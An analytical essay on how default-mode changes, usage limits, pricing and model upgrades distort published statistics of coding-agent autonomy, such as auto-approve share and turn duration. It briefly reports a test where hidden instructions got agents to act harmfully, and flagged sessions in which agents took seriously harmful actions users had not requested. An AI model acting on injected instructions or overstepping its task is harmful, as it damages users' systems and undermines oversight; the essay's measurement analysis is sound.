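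Companies that export Claude Code's logs could make only part of this comparison for March and August. For customers who turn on detailed logging, the events that record permission decisions have included the commands since 29 May. These events have included the permission mode only since 15 October. On 21 October Anthropic added an event for each action that a rule, a safety check or the auto mode classifier had stopped or referred to the user. This would have made prompts much easier to count, but Anthropic removed the event six days later.

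## When a more autonomous mode becomes the default

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, many users stopped making nearly all decisions about whether to approve Claude's actions at once. A classifier now reviews the actions instead, and most go ahead without a prompt. This is a larger change than removing one kind of prompt, which affects only a few decisions in each session.

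### The rollout

Auto mode began as a research preview for Team plan customers. *Code with Claude SF 2026* (2026), a conference report by FindSkill, dates the preview to 24 March 2026. Anthropic said at the time that Enterprise and API customers would get it within days. Users first had to start the program with a special option, which Anthropic dropped in April. In the first week of June, Anthropic (2026) added a setting that let customers of Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry opt in. *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports that these customers have not needed the setting since 10 July.

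These steps made auto mode easier to choose, but a session still used it only if the user or an administrator had chosen it. The default changed in stages, starting in August.

| Date in 2026 | Sessions that start in auto mode unless someone has set another mode |
|---|---|
| 14 August | New sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
| 25 September | Interactive sessions through cloud providers or with telemetry turned off |
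| 28 September | Interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, including Enterprise and the API |
| 29 September to 16 October | Non-interactive runs through cloud providers or with telemetry turned off |

According to Anthropic's changelog, Enterprise and API customers were the last to get auto mode as the default, on 28 September. But Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says the default has applied to everyone since version 2.1.283, which was probably released on 25 September, so some of these customers may have changed three days earlier. Administrators at other customers had made it the default well before then, as Garner Health did for all 550 of its employees.

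The changelog doesn't seem to have an entry for the 14 August change, although it records changes as small as the position of the mascot's feet. *PSA* (Hall, 2026), a news report from that day, confirms that the new default had taken effect. An analyst who looked for breaks only in the changelog could miss what was probably the year's largest. The missing entry may mean that Anthropic made the change from its own servers, in which case it would have reached users faster than the September changes, which came with new client versions.

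Some of the September changes may barely show in Anthropic's figures. According to Anthropic's *Availability by model provider*, Claude Code does not send telemetry to Anthropic by default when customers use it through Bedrock, Google Cloud, Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS. A bank that runs Claude Code through Bedrock could see a large jump in its own logs while Anthropic's published series barely changes.

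The temporary change to non-interactive runs would appear as a rise and then a fall about two and a half weeks later. In late October Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, starting with Pro, Max and Team. A series that combines Claude Code with those apps would have another break around the end of October.

### Who moved and who had a choice

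On 14 August, people who had never saved a permission mode got a notice, and their new sessions started in auto mode. People who had saved a different mode could get a one-time prompt to switch. Nothing changed for anyone with a pinned default, such as one a Team administrator had set for the whole organization.

Some people without a saved mode liked approving each action. Before August, they had no reason to save that preference, because Claude Code already worked that way. The new default changed the mode for them as well as for people who had never thought about it. Some of them presumably switched back once they noticed.

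The answers to the one-time prompt are not entirely reliable either. Until a fix on 28 August, the prompt could appear while someone was typing, and pressing Enter to send their message could answer the prompt. If Enter meant yes, some people accepted auto mode by accident in the first two weeks.

Anthropic also kept encouraging people to switch. On 26 August it added a tip to permission prompts for shell commands, with an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode in one keystroke. On 23 September it added an estimate of how many of the user's recent prompts auto mode could have handled. On 29 September it extended the one-time prompt to people who use cloud providers or have telemetry turned off.

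### The expected break

Suppose 40% of a product's sessions already run without a person approving each action, and the other 60% are manual. The company makes the more autonomous mode the default, and 70% of the manual sessions switch because their users had never saved a mode. The autonomous share rises by 42 points to 82%, even though no user has made a new decision to trust the agent.

Some of the 42 points would come later, from people who accept the one-time prompt. If 30 points came from users without a saved mode and 12 from users who accepted, the share would jump from 40% to 70% and then climb to 82% over several weeks. Daily users would see the prompt almost at once, and occasional users only when they next opened the program. The last 12 points reflect a decision, but accepting a company's suggestion with one click is weaker evidence of trust than finding the setting unprompted.

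People who switch back would lower the share during the same weeks. A flat line after the jump could mean that nobody was changing modes, or that as many people were leaving auto mode as were joining it. Counting switches in each direction would distinguish the two cases.

The number of prompts should fall sharply. If manual sessions average ten prompts each and auto mode sessions have none, 1,000 sessions produce 6,000 prompts before the change and 1,800 after it. The actual fall would be somewhat smaller because auto mode still prompts the user in some cases. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Since 1 September, it has also prompted the user once before Claude first reads a file outside the working folders.

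The remaining approval prompts go disproportionately to people who chose to keep manual approval. These people may well refuse more often than those who stopped using it, so the 97% approval rate from before the change is a poor baseline for later approval rates.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a series that covers the weeks before and after 14 August. Its large usage study ends in April. The August announcement says that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns off nearly all permission checks, but doesn't give the share that started in auto mode. The announcement also reports that auto mode users at Team and Enterprise customers submit about 25% more pull requests. That figure compares people who had chosen auto mode with people who hadn't, so it is weak evidence of what happens when the default moves everyone else to auto mode.

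### Whether a classifier's approval counts

The 82% figure counts a session as auto-approved if no person approves each action. Another analyst could reasonably count only sessions in which nothing checks the actions. Anthropic's descriptions of auto mode support both readings. Anthropic called it "a safer way to skip permissions" in one March post, which suggests that auto mode sessions belong with the unsupervised ones. But Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf", which suggests that actions are still approved, by Claude instead of a person.

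The choice can reverse the direction of the break. Suppose 25% of all sessions are in bypass mode and 15% are in auto mode, which together make up the 40% without human approval. After the change, 42 percentage points move from manual to auto mode, as before. Some bypass users also get the one-time prompt, and those who accept it account for 5% of all sessions.

| Per 1,000 sessions | Before | After |
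|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode | 250 | 200 |
| Auto mode | 150 | 620 |
| Manual mode | 600 | 180 |
| Share without a person approving each action | 40% | 82% |
| Share with neither a person nor a classifier checking | 25% | 20% |

Autonomy has doubled under the first definition and fallen by a fifth under the second. Both figures correctly describe the same sessions, so a company that publishes an auto-approve share needs to say which definition it uses. Publishing the share for each of the three modes would be better still, because readers could then compute either figure.

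The series under the second definition probably also has a smaller break on 1 September, when Claude Code began to ignore bypass mode if a project's own settings file had made it the default. Users who relied on such a file and had saved no other mode would then have started in auto mode if that was already the default on their plan. This would have lowered the share without any check and left the share without human approval unchanged.

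Counting sessions also doesn't show how individual actions are checked. Auto mode sets aside broad saved rules, such as one that allows any Python command, and sends the commands they covered to the classifier. Suppose a manual session has 60 file reads that need no approval, 30 Python commands covered by a saved rule, and 10 commands that the user approves. In auto mode, the classifier reviews all 40 commands. Human approvals fall from 10 to 0, but actions that neither the user nor the classifier reviews also fall, from 90 to 60.

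Broad rules like this one were common before the change, and 62% of users had used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. Many sessions logged as manual already had little human supervision, so counting sessions overstates how much supervision the move to auto mode removed.

For accident risk, how well commands are checked matters as well as who checks them. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. People may do better on their own projects, but with a gap this large, it would be hard to defend treating every manual session as safer than every auto mode session.

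The same problem arises in comparisons between products. A single auto-approve share for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would combine its Auto-review and Full Access modes, which have very different risks. Anthropic, which sells a competing product, commissioned a test that used hidden instructions to try to make agents do something harmful. With GPT-5.6 Sol, these attacks succeeded 19% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.8% in Auto-review. The exact rates may be out of date because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

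### Labels and comparisons between modes

Company logs from August aren't always enough to make these distinctions. Claude Code exports an event for each permission decision, but until 15 October these events didn't distinguish the classifier's decisions from those of saved rules. A company that kept only these events would see human approvals disappear in August but couldn't tell whether a classifier or a rule had replaced the person.

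The settings value for manual mode can also mislead analysts. Anthropic renamed the mode from "default" to "Manual" in July, but the value is still `default`. Manual mode has not been the default for new sessions on most plans since 14 August, so a new session on those plans with the value `default` is not using the default mode.

Users can also switch modes during a session. The 25% figure for bypass mode is based on the mode in which sessions start, while the February study counted sessions that ran without any manual approval. A session that starts in auto mode and returns to manual approval after several blocks counts as auto-approved under the first method but not the second. If this happened in one in twenty of the 620 auto mode sessions above, the 82% would fall to about 79%.

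Reporting each mode separately doesn't remove the break, because the new default changes who uses each mode. Excluding bypass mode, suppose users interrupt Claude in 10% of the original 150 auto mode sessions. Users who move with the new default are more cautious and interrupt in 20% of their 420 sessions, while those who stay in manual mode interrupt in 30% of their 180 sessions.

Before the change, the interruption rate is 10% in auto mode and 23% in manual mode. Afterward, the rates are 17% and 30%. Both rise by about seven points, even though no one interrupts more often than before and the overall rate stays at 20.4%.

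Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manual ones contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. At that time, people were in auto mode because they or their administrators had chosen it. If Anthropic repeated the comparison on sessions from October, the gap could change simply because the new default had moved people with different habits and projects into auto mode.

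### The February curve

The new default also changes the meaning of the February curve, in which the auto-approve share rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users then had to switch from manual approval themselves, so the curve showed how many had done so at each level of experience. This was true whether the rise came from growing trust, as Anthropic suggested, or from preferences that users already had.

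If classifier-checked sessions count as auto-approved, newcomers who start in auto mode have an auto-approval rate of 100% at first. The rate can then only stay level or fall, as some of them find the setting and switch to manual approval. It now measures how many people have not yet rejected more autonomy, rather than how many have chosen it.

Changing the default can reverse the trend in the auto-approve share even if users' preferences stay the same. Suppose that out of 100 equally active new users, 40 want to skip approvals, 20 want to approve each action, and 40 will keep whatever mode they are given. Under the old default, the auto-approve share starts at zero and rises to 40% as the first group finds the setting. Under the new default, it starts at 100% and falls to 80% as the second group finds the setting.

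Together, the two end points suggest that 40% of these users want autonomy enough to seek it out, 20% dislike it enough to turn it off, and the remaining 40% keep whichever mode is the default. Neither curve alone could show how large that last group is. For real users, the estimate would also depend on people who signed up before and after the change having similar preferences, and on auto mode appealing to the same people as the older ways of skipping approval. The second condition is doubtful, since some people who would never use bypass mode may be comfortable with a classifier.

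A chart that included users regardless of sign-up date would be even harder to interpret. The February curve covers only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so those who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged nearly five sessions a day or more. Someone who joined on 14 August 2026 and ran five Claude Code sessions a day would not reach 750 until January 2027. In a chart made in early December, nearly all of the most experienced users would therefore have joined under the old default, while the newest users would have joined under the new one.

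Experienced users are also more likely to have saved a mode, which exempted them from the automatic switch. If 90% of newcomers' sessions and 75% of experienced users' sessions ran without human approval, the line would slope downward with experience. A reader who remembered the February chart might conclude that people now lose trust in the agent as they use it more, even if no one's trust had changed.

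## When prices or usage limits change

An agent that no longer waits for approvals can still stop because its user has reached a usage limit. If the company raises the limit, the longest turns get longer even though users give the agent the same jobs. A new price can also shift the series by changing which jobs people think are worth running.

### How a limit stops a run

Most paid Claude plans have a weekly limit and a session limit that resets every five hours, according to Anthropic. When a user reaches either one, Claude Code blocks further requests until that limit resets, even in the middle of a turn. Switching models helps only when the user has hit a separate limit on one model family. Usage counts toward the session and weekly limits at the same time, and Anthropic warns that a single burst of work by many agents can use up the whole week's allowance before the session limit resets.

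Spending budgets work similarly but limit money. An employer can cap each developer's monthly spending or give a team one shared budget. With a shared budget, a run can stop because colleagues have spent the money. Per-token billing has no fixed stopping point. Each extra step adds to the bill, and the user decides whether a long run is worth the cost. Claude subscribers can also buy usage credits to continue past a plan limit at per-token prices.

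Limits also prevent some runs from starting. Claude Code can warn users when they have used, say, 85% of their session limit. Someone who sees this may well put off a big job, in which case the log contains no turn for it.

Anthropic also applies temporary throttles that don't depend on how much allowance a user has left. Until 2 July 2026, a throttle ended a subscriber's turn. Claude Code now waits and retries, so some turns that would have failed continue, and their duration probably includes the wait.

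### Censored durations

Statisticians call a duration censored when something cuts off the observation before the event of interest. For an agent's turn under a limit,

recorded duration = min(intended duration, time the allowance permits)

where the intended duration is how long the turn would have lasted without the limit.

Suppose 300 of 100,000 turns would run past 60 minutes, but the allowance stops every turn at 40. The 99.9th percentile is roughly the 100th longest turn, so it is 40 minutes. If users then start giving the agent jobs twice as long, those 300 turns would need more than two hours, but they still stop at 40 minutes and the chart stays flat. If the company later doubles the allowance, the 99.9th percentile jumps to 80 minutes overnight, although users changed nothing that day and the median stays the same.

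In practice, usage limits don't cap every turn at the same length. Claude's allowance depends on how much work the models do, and what remains depends on what the user ran earlier in the window, so some turns stop after 10 minutes while others run for hours.

A limit that affects few people can still lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length. Willison (2025) quotes a notice in which Anthropic estimated that its new weekly limits would apply to less than 5% of subscribers. If those subscribers account for 10% of turns and the limits cut off 1% of theirs, they cut off one turn in a thousand overall. The notice also says that some users were running Claude Code around the clock, so the affected turns may well have been among the longest.

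### Using the stop reason

If the log records why each turn stopped, an analyst can partly undo the censoring. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, treats a turn that hit a limit as one that would have lasted at least that long. It estimates the share of turns that would last longer than t as

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), multiplied over all times tᵢ up to t

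Here nᵢ is the number of turns still running just before time tᵢ, including those that a limit later stops, and dᵢ is the number that end at tᵢ for any reason other than a limit.

Suppose 400 of 100,000 turns are still running at 40 minutes, and limits then stop 200 of them. Of the other 200, 100 are still running at 60 minutes and 50 at 90 minutes. In the raw data, 0.1% of turns last more than 60 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 60 minutes. The estimator starts from the 0.4% of turns that reached 40 minutes and assumes that, without limits, all of them would have continued like the 200 that limits didn't stop. Half of those 200 lasted past 60 minutes and a quarter lasted past 90, so S(60) = 0.2% and S(90) = 0.1%, and the corrected 99.9th percentile is 90 minutes.

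This correction assumes that the 200 stopped turns would have continued like the other 200, which is doubtful. A turn in which several agents work at once uses up the allowance quickly, while one that spends an hour waiting for a build uses little and is less likely to be stopped. The lengths of the remaining turns then mostly reflect how long builds take. If 80% of the stopped turns would have lasted past 60 minutes, the true share is 0.26% instead of 0.2%, but the log would be the same. Without the assumption, the log shows only that the share is between 0.1% and 0.3%.

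Applying the estimator separately to each group of users with the same plan and similar recent usage makes the assumption more plausible. Claude Code's exported telemetry has included the user's plan since 3 November. Grouping users can't recover the jobs they never started. The estimator also can't help when every turn stops at 40 minutes, because the data then contain no turns longer than that. In that case, the analyst can report only that the percentile is at least 40 minutes.

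Anthropic says Claude Code's optional traces mark failed model requests as errors, but the error code doesn't always show why a turn stopped, because a spending limit and a temporary throttle can both produce a 429. The February post doesn't explain how the published series treats turns that hit a limit.

How a company records interrupted turns has mattered more since 17 August, when Claude Code began to continue sessions automatically after a limit resets. The desktop app had just gained a similar option for session limits but not weekly ones (Anthropic, 2026). Suppose a job runs for 40 minutes, waits two hours for the reset and finishes 20 minutes later. A company could record this as two turns of 40 and 20 minutes, one turn of 60 minutes, or one of three hours. Only the 60 minutes reflects the work the user delegated. If the company counts the wait, limits now lengthen the longest recorded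 turns instead of shortening them as they did before.

### Anthropic's changing limits

Anthropic changed Claude Code's limits at least six times between August 2025 and September 2026.

| Date | Five-hour limit | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | Unchanged | New caps, one for all models and one for Opus 4 |
| 25–31 December 2025 | Doubled | Doubled |
| 13–28 March 2026 | Doubled outside weekday peak hours | Extra off-peak use doesn't count |
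| 6 May 2026 | Doubled, and peak-hours reduction ends for Pro and Max | Unchanged |
| 13 May 2026 | Unchanged | 50% higher, temporarily |
| 14 September 2026 | No change reported | Permanent 25% rise replaces the temporary 50% |

The first weekly caps (The Decoder, *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August*, 2025) took effect about a month before the February chart begins. They may have lowered its starting level but could not have caused a break within it.

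The December change came just before the chart's early January peak. Anthropic's *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* (2025) doubled the limits for Pro and Max subscribers for one week, and a trailing seven-day average would include some of that week until 6 January. The promotion may therefore have raised the peak, and with it the headline figure of over 45 minutes. It does not explain the decline well, because the decline began in mid-January, about a week after the promotion left the average. Team and Enterprise users didn't get the higher limits, so a similar peak in their turns would suggest another cause.

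Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) left the limits unchanged between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays. An analyst could compare turns that start shortly before and after 2 p.m., but people who knew about the promotion may have saved long jobs for the afternoon, which would exaggerate the difference.

The two increases in May came a week apart, on 6 May (Ars Technica, *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX*, 2026) and 13 May (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). Logging which limit caused each stop would help to separate their effects. The first increase should reduce stops at the session limit, though people who can do more per session may reach the weekly cap sooner.

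The end of the weekly increase is hard to date from Anthropic's notices. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) gave an end date of 19 July, and the later notice gave 31 August. According to Notebookcheck, Anthropic extended the promotion four times and replaced it on 14 September with a permanent increase of 25%. This was a 17% cut from the summer level, from 150% of the old limit to 125%. The earlier deadlines may also have affected the series, because anyone who expected to lose the extra allowance on 19 July had a reason to run big jobs before then, even though the limit didn't change on that date.

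### From requests to tokens at Cursor and GitHub

The AI code editor Cursor used to limit users to 500 requests a month, with requests to Sonnet models counting double, according to the company's explanation in *Cursor* (Willison, 2025). A long request used no more of the allowance than a short one, so users had a reason to combine several jobs into one request. That reason disappeared on 16 June 2025, when Cursor switched its Pro plan to an allowance of at least $20 of model use a month. If a user who previously combined three 10-minute jobs now sends them separately, one 30-minute turn becomes three 10-minute turns.

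According to Cursor's *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes*, the company also removed its limits on tool calls per request, which would allow longer turns. A before-and-after comparison would show only the net effect of this change and the new prices. It is also uncertain when users responded to the prices, because many were confused by them. Cursor (2025) offered refunds for unexpected charges between 16 June and 4 July, and people who didn't know they were paying more could hardly have cut back in response.

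GitHub made a similar change to Copilot, its coding assistant, on 1 June 2026. GitHub (2026) explained that under the old system, a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same. Copilot plans now include credits that run down as users consume tokens. Users who exhausted their old allowance could keep working on a cheaper model. GitHub removed this option, so long runs that would have continued on a weaker model may now stop. Business customers got $30 of monthly credits per user for the first three months and $19 after that, so they faced a second cut, of 37%, in September.

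Subscribers with annual plans also faced a price change on 1 June, so they are not a clean comparison group. They kept the old system until their plans expired, but that day GitHub raised their model multipliers, which set how much of the allowance each model uses.

Users also had time to prepare. GitHub announced the June pricing change on 27 April (Foley, 2026, *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*) and planned to show customers a preview of their new bills from early May. Anyone planning a long job had a reason to run it before June. Suppose users normally start 1,000 long jobs a week and move 200 of them from the first two weeks of June to the last two weeks of May. The weekly count then falls 18%, from 1,100 before the change to 900 after it, even though the four-week total is the same.

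Leaving out the weeks around the change removes most of this rush, but the baseline then has to end before 27 April. The week before that is also unsuitable, because GitHub had just introduced temporary changes to individual plans and paused some new business subscriptions. GitHub also promised to loosen usage limits once the new billing was in effect, which adds another change after 1 June.

### Users who leave or upgrade

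None of the three companies appears to have published measured effects of these changes on turn duration or the auto-approve share. The evidence that users switch products is mostly anecdotal. When Anthropic changed its rules for using subscriptions with other companies' agent software in May 2026, some people on X said they were moving to Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). OpenAI was offering new business customers two free months at the time. Axios does not report how many people actually switched.

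Losing a few users could noticeably lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length. Suppose that, in a sample of 100,000 turns, a price rise drives away the users behind 50 of the 100 longest turns and hardly anyone else. The 99.9th percentile then falls to about the length of what used to be the 150th longest turn. If the tail is as steep as in Jellyfish's data, the figure drops from 45 minutes to about 36, even though the remaining users haven't changed their behavior.

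Upgrades can make turns longer. Anthropic's Ultra plan has no five-hour limit for verified accounts, so a user who moves to it can finish jobs that the session limit used to cut off. The overall percentile for turn length may then rise even though the user is delegating the same work. Analysts can follow the same people before and after a change to see whether their turns got longer, but they have to report separately on users who left, because those users have no later turns.

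### The billing change of 7 August

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the tokens that auto mode's classifier uses, which made auto mode slightly cheaper. One week later, auto mode became the default on those plans. Both changes should raise the share of sessions in auto mode.

The effect of the billing change was probably small, since Anthropic says the classifier uses only a few extra tokens per tool call. But the data can't confirm this, because the week between the two changes contains only one of each weekday. In a trailing seven-day average, a sudden change on 7 August would reach its full size on 13 August, the day before the default changed. A gradual response would be even harder to isolate. If free classification added 0.2 percentage points a day for 30 days, only 1.4 of the six points would appear before 14 August,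 and an analyst would probably attribute the other 4.6 to the new default.

Anthropic also announced the new default on 7 August, so some users may have switched early and others may have saved manual mode to avoid it. Changes in turn duration are even harder to attribute, because Anthropic also changed how subagents run on 13 August and introduced automatic continuation after a limit on 17 August.

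People who had made auto mode their default before August are the most useful group, because the new default didn't change their setting. If the classifier's tokens had counted toward their plan limits, they could now run slightly longer before reaching a limit, and a change in their turns between 7 and 13 August would be some evidence of this. Their data can't show how many other people the free classifier attracted to auto mode. Data from enterprise and API customers probably can't either, since Anthropic planned to make both changes for them within the same month. For the auto-approve share, an analyst can reasonably estimate only the combined effect of the two changes.

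## When the underlying model is replaced

Replacing the model inside an agent can change how long its turns last, even if the interface, the price and the user's requests stay the same. The change has several effects at once, some of which lengthen turns while others shorten them.

| Effect of a new model | Long turns become | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| It generates text faster | Shorter | As soon as a user switches |
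| It needs fewer steps for the same job | Shorter | As soon as a user switches |
| It finishes jobs on which the old model gave up | Usually longer | As soon as a user switches |
| It asks fewer questions | Longer | As soon as a user switches |
| It gives more work to background subagents | Shorter in the main conversation | As soon as a user switches |
| Users try bigger jobs | Longer | Over weeks or months |

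According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), a larger model finishes hard work in fewer steps than a smaller one, but uses more tokens on routine work because it does extra checking. Upgrading to a larger model could therefore shorten hard turns and lengthen easy ones.

The frequency of clarifying questions is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) describes Opus 4.7 as better than Opus 4.6 at working through ambiguous tasks with little direction, which should mean fewer questions and longer turns. But users also give a better model harder tasks, and in Anthropic's February data Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The harder tasks therefore probably offset some of the expected drop in questions.

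New models also tend to arrive alongside new features. In the last week of May 2026, Anthropic made Opus 4.8 the default on some plans and introduced dynamic workflows, in which Claude writes a script that runs many subagents in the background (Anthropic, 2026). If turns in the main conversation got shorter that week, an analyst could not tell from the date alone whether the model or the workflows caused the change.

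The slowest effect of a new model is the change in what people ask for. Anthropic's *Model configuration* advises users of Fable, its most capable model line, to hand over work they would normally break into pieces. A user who takes this advice might replace three 15-minute turns with one 45-minute turn, but probably not on the day the model is released.

### Speed

Fast mode is a rare change that affects only speed, because it runs the same model on a faster serving setup. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, it mainly speeds up text generation, not the wait before each response starts. Tests and builds take as long as before.

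Suppose text generation takes up 60% of a 45-minute turn, or 27 minutes. At fast mode's 2.5 times the normal speed, it takes 10.8 minutes. The other 18 minutes don't change, so the turn now lasts about 29 minutes. In general,

new duration = old duration × (1 − g + g/k)

where g is the share of the turn spent generating text and k is the speed-up. If g were only 26%, the share of the night that Blahunka's agents spent working (a figure that also counts idle time between turns), the turn would shrink only to 38 minutes. Even an infinitely fast model would leave 33 minutes of waiting.

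The effect on a published series depends on how many people use the faster setting. Willison (2026) reports that fast mode launched on 7 February 2026 as an option costing six times the normal price, with a 50% discount for the first nine days or so. If a tenth of all turns used it and each of those became 36% shorter, the 99.9th percentile of turn length would fall from 45 minutes to about 44, assuming a tail as steep as the one in Jellyfish's data. If a new default model brought the same speed-up to everyone, the percentile would fall to 29 minutes.

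Analysts should group turns by the speed at which the model actually ran. The API response includes a field for this speed, which can differ from the speed the user requested. According to Anthropic, a fast request for Opus 4.6 now succeeds but runs at standard speed. Fast mode on Opus 4.8 was due to end on 30 November, and Anthropic told fast mode users to move to Opus 5.5 to keep the extra speed. Users who did so changed models without changing their speed setting.

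### One release, many dates

Claude Code added Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it became the model people get when they choose Fable. No plan defaults to a Fable model, so the switch affected only people who had picked one or whose organization had. The changelog and Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* show that these users did not all move on the same day.

| Group | When Fable 5.2 takes over |
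|---|---|
| Pro and Max users with a saved choice of Fable 5.1 | As soon as they install the new client version |
| Team and Enterprise users with a saved choice of Fable 5.1 | Once their organization allows Fable 5.2 |
| Enterprise roles that already have a Fable model, if the administrator does nothing | Seven days after launch |
| Enterprise organizations whose administrator opts out | Not until the administrator enables it |
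| Users who go back to Fable 5.1 by name | When they choose to switch again |

A resumed session usually keeps its old model, so a long project may stay on Fable 5.1 after its owner's new sessions have switched to the replacement model.

A seven-day average can hide the seven-day delay between user groups. Suppose Pro and Max users all switch on 9 November and Enterprise users on 16 November. The first step reaches its full size in the average on 15 November, and the second starts to appear the next day. If the steps are about equally large, the chart shows one steady rise over two weeks.

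Price also affects who runs the new model. Fable is part of the Max and Ultra plans, but people on Pro plans and standard Team seats pay for it with usage credits. Anthropic gave subscribers on eligible plans extra Fable usage for a limited time after the 5.2 launch, so the share of turns on Fable may have risen in November and fallen when the offer ended. The share could also have fallen in July, when a promotion that included Fable 5 in subscribers' weekly limits ended. Any Pro users who then went back to a cheaper model changed the mix of models without a new release.

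A new default model can also be a bigger change for some users than for others. Before version 2.1.280, Claude Code started Pro and Team Standard users on Sonnet 5, and Max, Team Premium and Enterprise users on Opus 5. Version 2.1.280 moved all of them to Opus 5.5. Max users got the next version of the same model line, while Pro users moved to a larger and more expensive line. A single estimate of "the Opus 5.5 effect" would average these two different changes. Customers who use Claude Code through Microsoft Foundry still start on Sonnet 4.5.

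Other products also stagger their releases. When GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 to Copilot in June, it rolled the model out gradually and left it off for Business and Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled it. The launch date therefore marks when the first Copilot users could have switched, but gives little indication of when most users did.

According to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the company lost the ability to offer Fable 5 for a time and later restored access. If long turns became shorter when the model was withdrawn and longer when it came back, that would be better evidence of a model effect than the launch alone, because a steady trend such as growing trust would not reverse on those two dates.

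### Changes under the same model name

In March and April 2026, Claude Code users complained that Claude had become worse, although the model names had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes. The last column below is inferred because Anthropic reported effects on quality and delay but not on turn duration.

| In force | Change | Likely effect on turns |
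|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | The default effort level is medium instead of high | Shorter, with more questions |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug keeps deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that have been idle for over an hour | Longer if Claude repeats work, shorter if users reach their limits sooner |
| 16 to 20 April | The system prompt, Claude's standing instructions, tells it to write at most 25 words between tool calls | Slightly shorter |

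Between 4 March and 20 April, only the five full days from 11 to 15 April were free of all three changes, so any seven-day average within those weeks includes affected days. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April together with the new instruction, so its first four days in Claude Code are a poor sample of how it normally behaves. Anthropic removed the instruction after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

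API customers used the same models without the three changes, so they would be a natural comparison group. But Anthropic can compare only single actions on the API, not turns.

The change in effort level probably affected autonomy the most. Claude Code sends this setting to the model with every request, and it influences how many files Claude reads, how much it checks and how far it gets before returning to the user. At low effort, Claude tends to ask for more context instead of using tokens to work something out. In an example from Anthropic, the same prompt produces about seven times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort. If a 5-minute turn included 3 minutes of text generation, that increase would lengthen it to 23 minutes, not counting any extra tests. Most users stayed on medium after the March change, even though Claude Code showed notices about the setting and made it easier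 to adjust.

Higher effort may not always mean fewer interruptions. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, a guide to the company's agent for office work, Fable 5 checks in more during a job at higher effort. Some of those check-ins may be progress reports that don't end the turn. Still, an analyst should measure the effect in each product separately.

Holding the effort level fixed doesn't make results comparable across models, because Anthropic calibrates the scale separately for each one. Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, so comparing both at "high" compares different amounts of work. Opus 5.5 defaults to medium and Opus 5 to high, and in Anthropic's tests Opus 5.5 at medium did at least as well as Opus 5 at high. A comparison at the defaults measures the combined effect of the model and the setting, so it is the right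 one for explaining a jump in the published series but not for judging the model alone.

Opus 5.5 ignores the general effort level in a user's settings file, so someone who had saved xhigh there for all models would start at medium after the upgrade. Since 3 November, subagents that run on a different model from the main conversation have used their own model's effort level instead of the session's.

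A company can also change how it serves a model. Anthropic found no such change behind the spring complaints, but people outside a company generally have little means of checking. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that operators of closed models can alter them silently, and that some services use routers that choose a model for each request.

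### Does smooth growth rule out better models?

In its February study, Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn duration rose smoothly across model releases. It reasoned that growth from model capability alone should have produced "sharp jumps with each new launch", so other factors were probably at work too, such as growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

A reader might not notice a sudden 10% increase. Growth from 25 to 45 minutes in about 100 days is 0.6% a day, so a 10% jump equals only 16 days of ordinary growth. At 35 minutes, it adds three and a half minutes. The seven-day average spreads that increase over a week, and gradual adoption spreads it over a much longer period.

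Suppose one release raised the percentile by 10% as users adopted it over four weeks, and everything else grew steadily. To reach 45 minutes on schedule, the series would grow by about 0.5% a day outside those four weeks and 0.8% a day during them. Few readers would notice the change in a chart. A 10% overall rise could also reflect a much larger effect on the people who switched. If the new model handled 40% of turns and made those turns 25% longer, the overall percentile would rise by about 11%, again assuming Jellyfish's tail.

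Several releases can make the curve look even smoother. If three models were released four weeks apart and each added 10% in this way, the series would grow by about 0.6% a day for the twelve weeks of adoption and 0.3% a day for the remaining two weeks. The curve would be nearly straight, even though the new models would account for almost half of the growth.

A large effect would be much harder to miss. If a single release had raised the percentile by 50% over four weeks, the series would have grown by 1.6% a day in that period and only 0.2% a day the rest of the time. The smooth curve is therefore good evidence against one dominant release, unless something else offset it, but weak evidence against several modest ones.

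The argument also depends on the assumption that a better model always lengthens turns. If a release made turns 10% shorter because the model was faster and 11% longer because it was more capable, the chart would show almost no change on the release date, even though the model had changed what people could delegate. A visible jump would not have proved that capability was the cause either, because a release can also bring a new effort level or feature.

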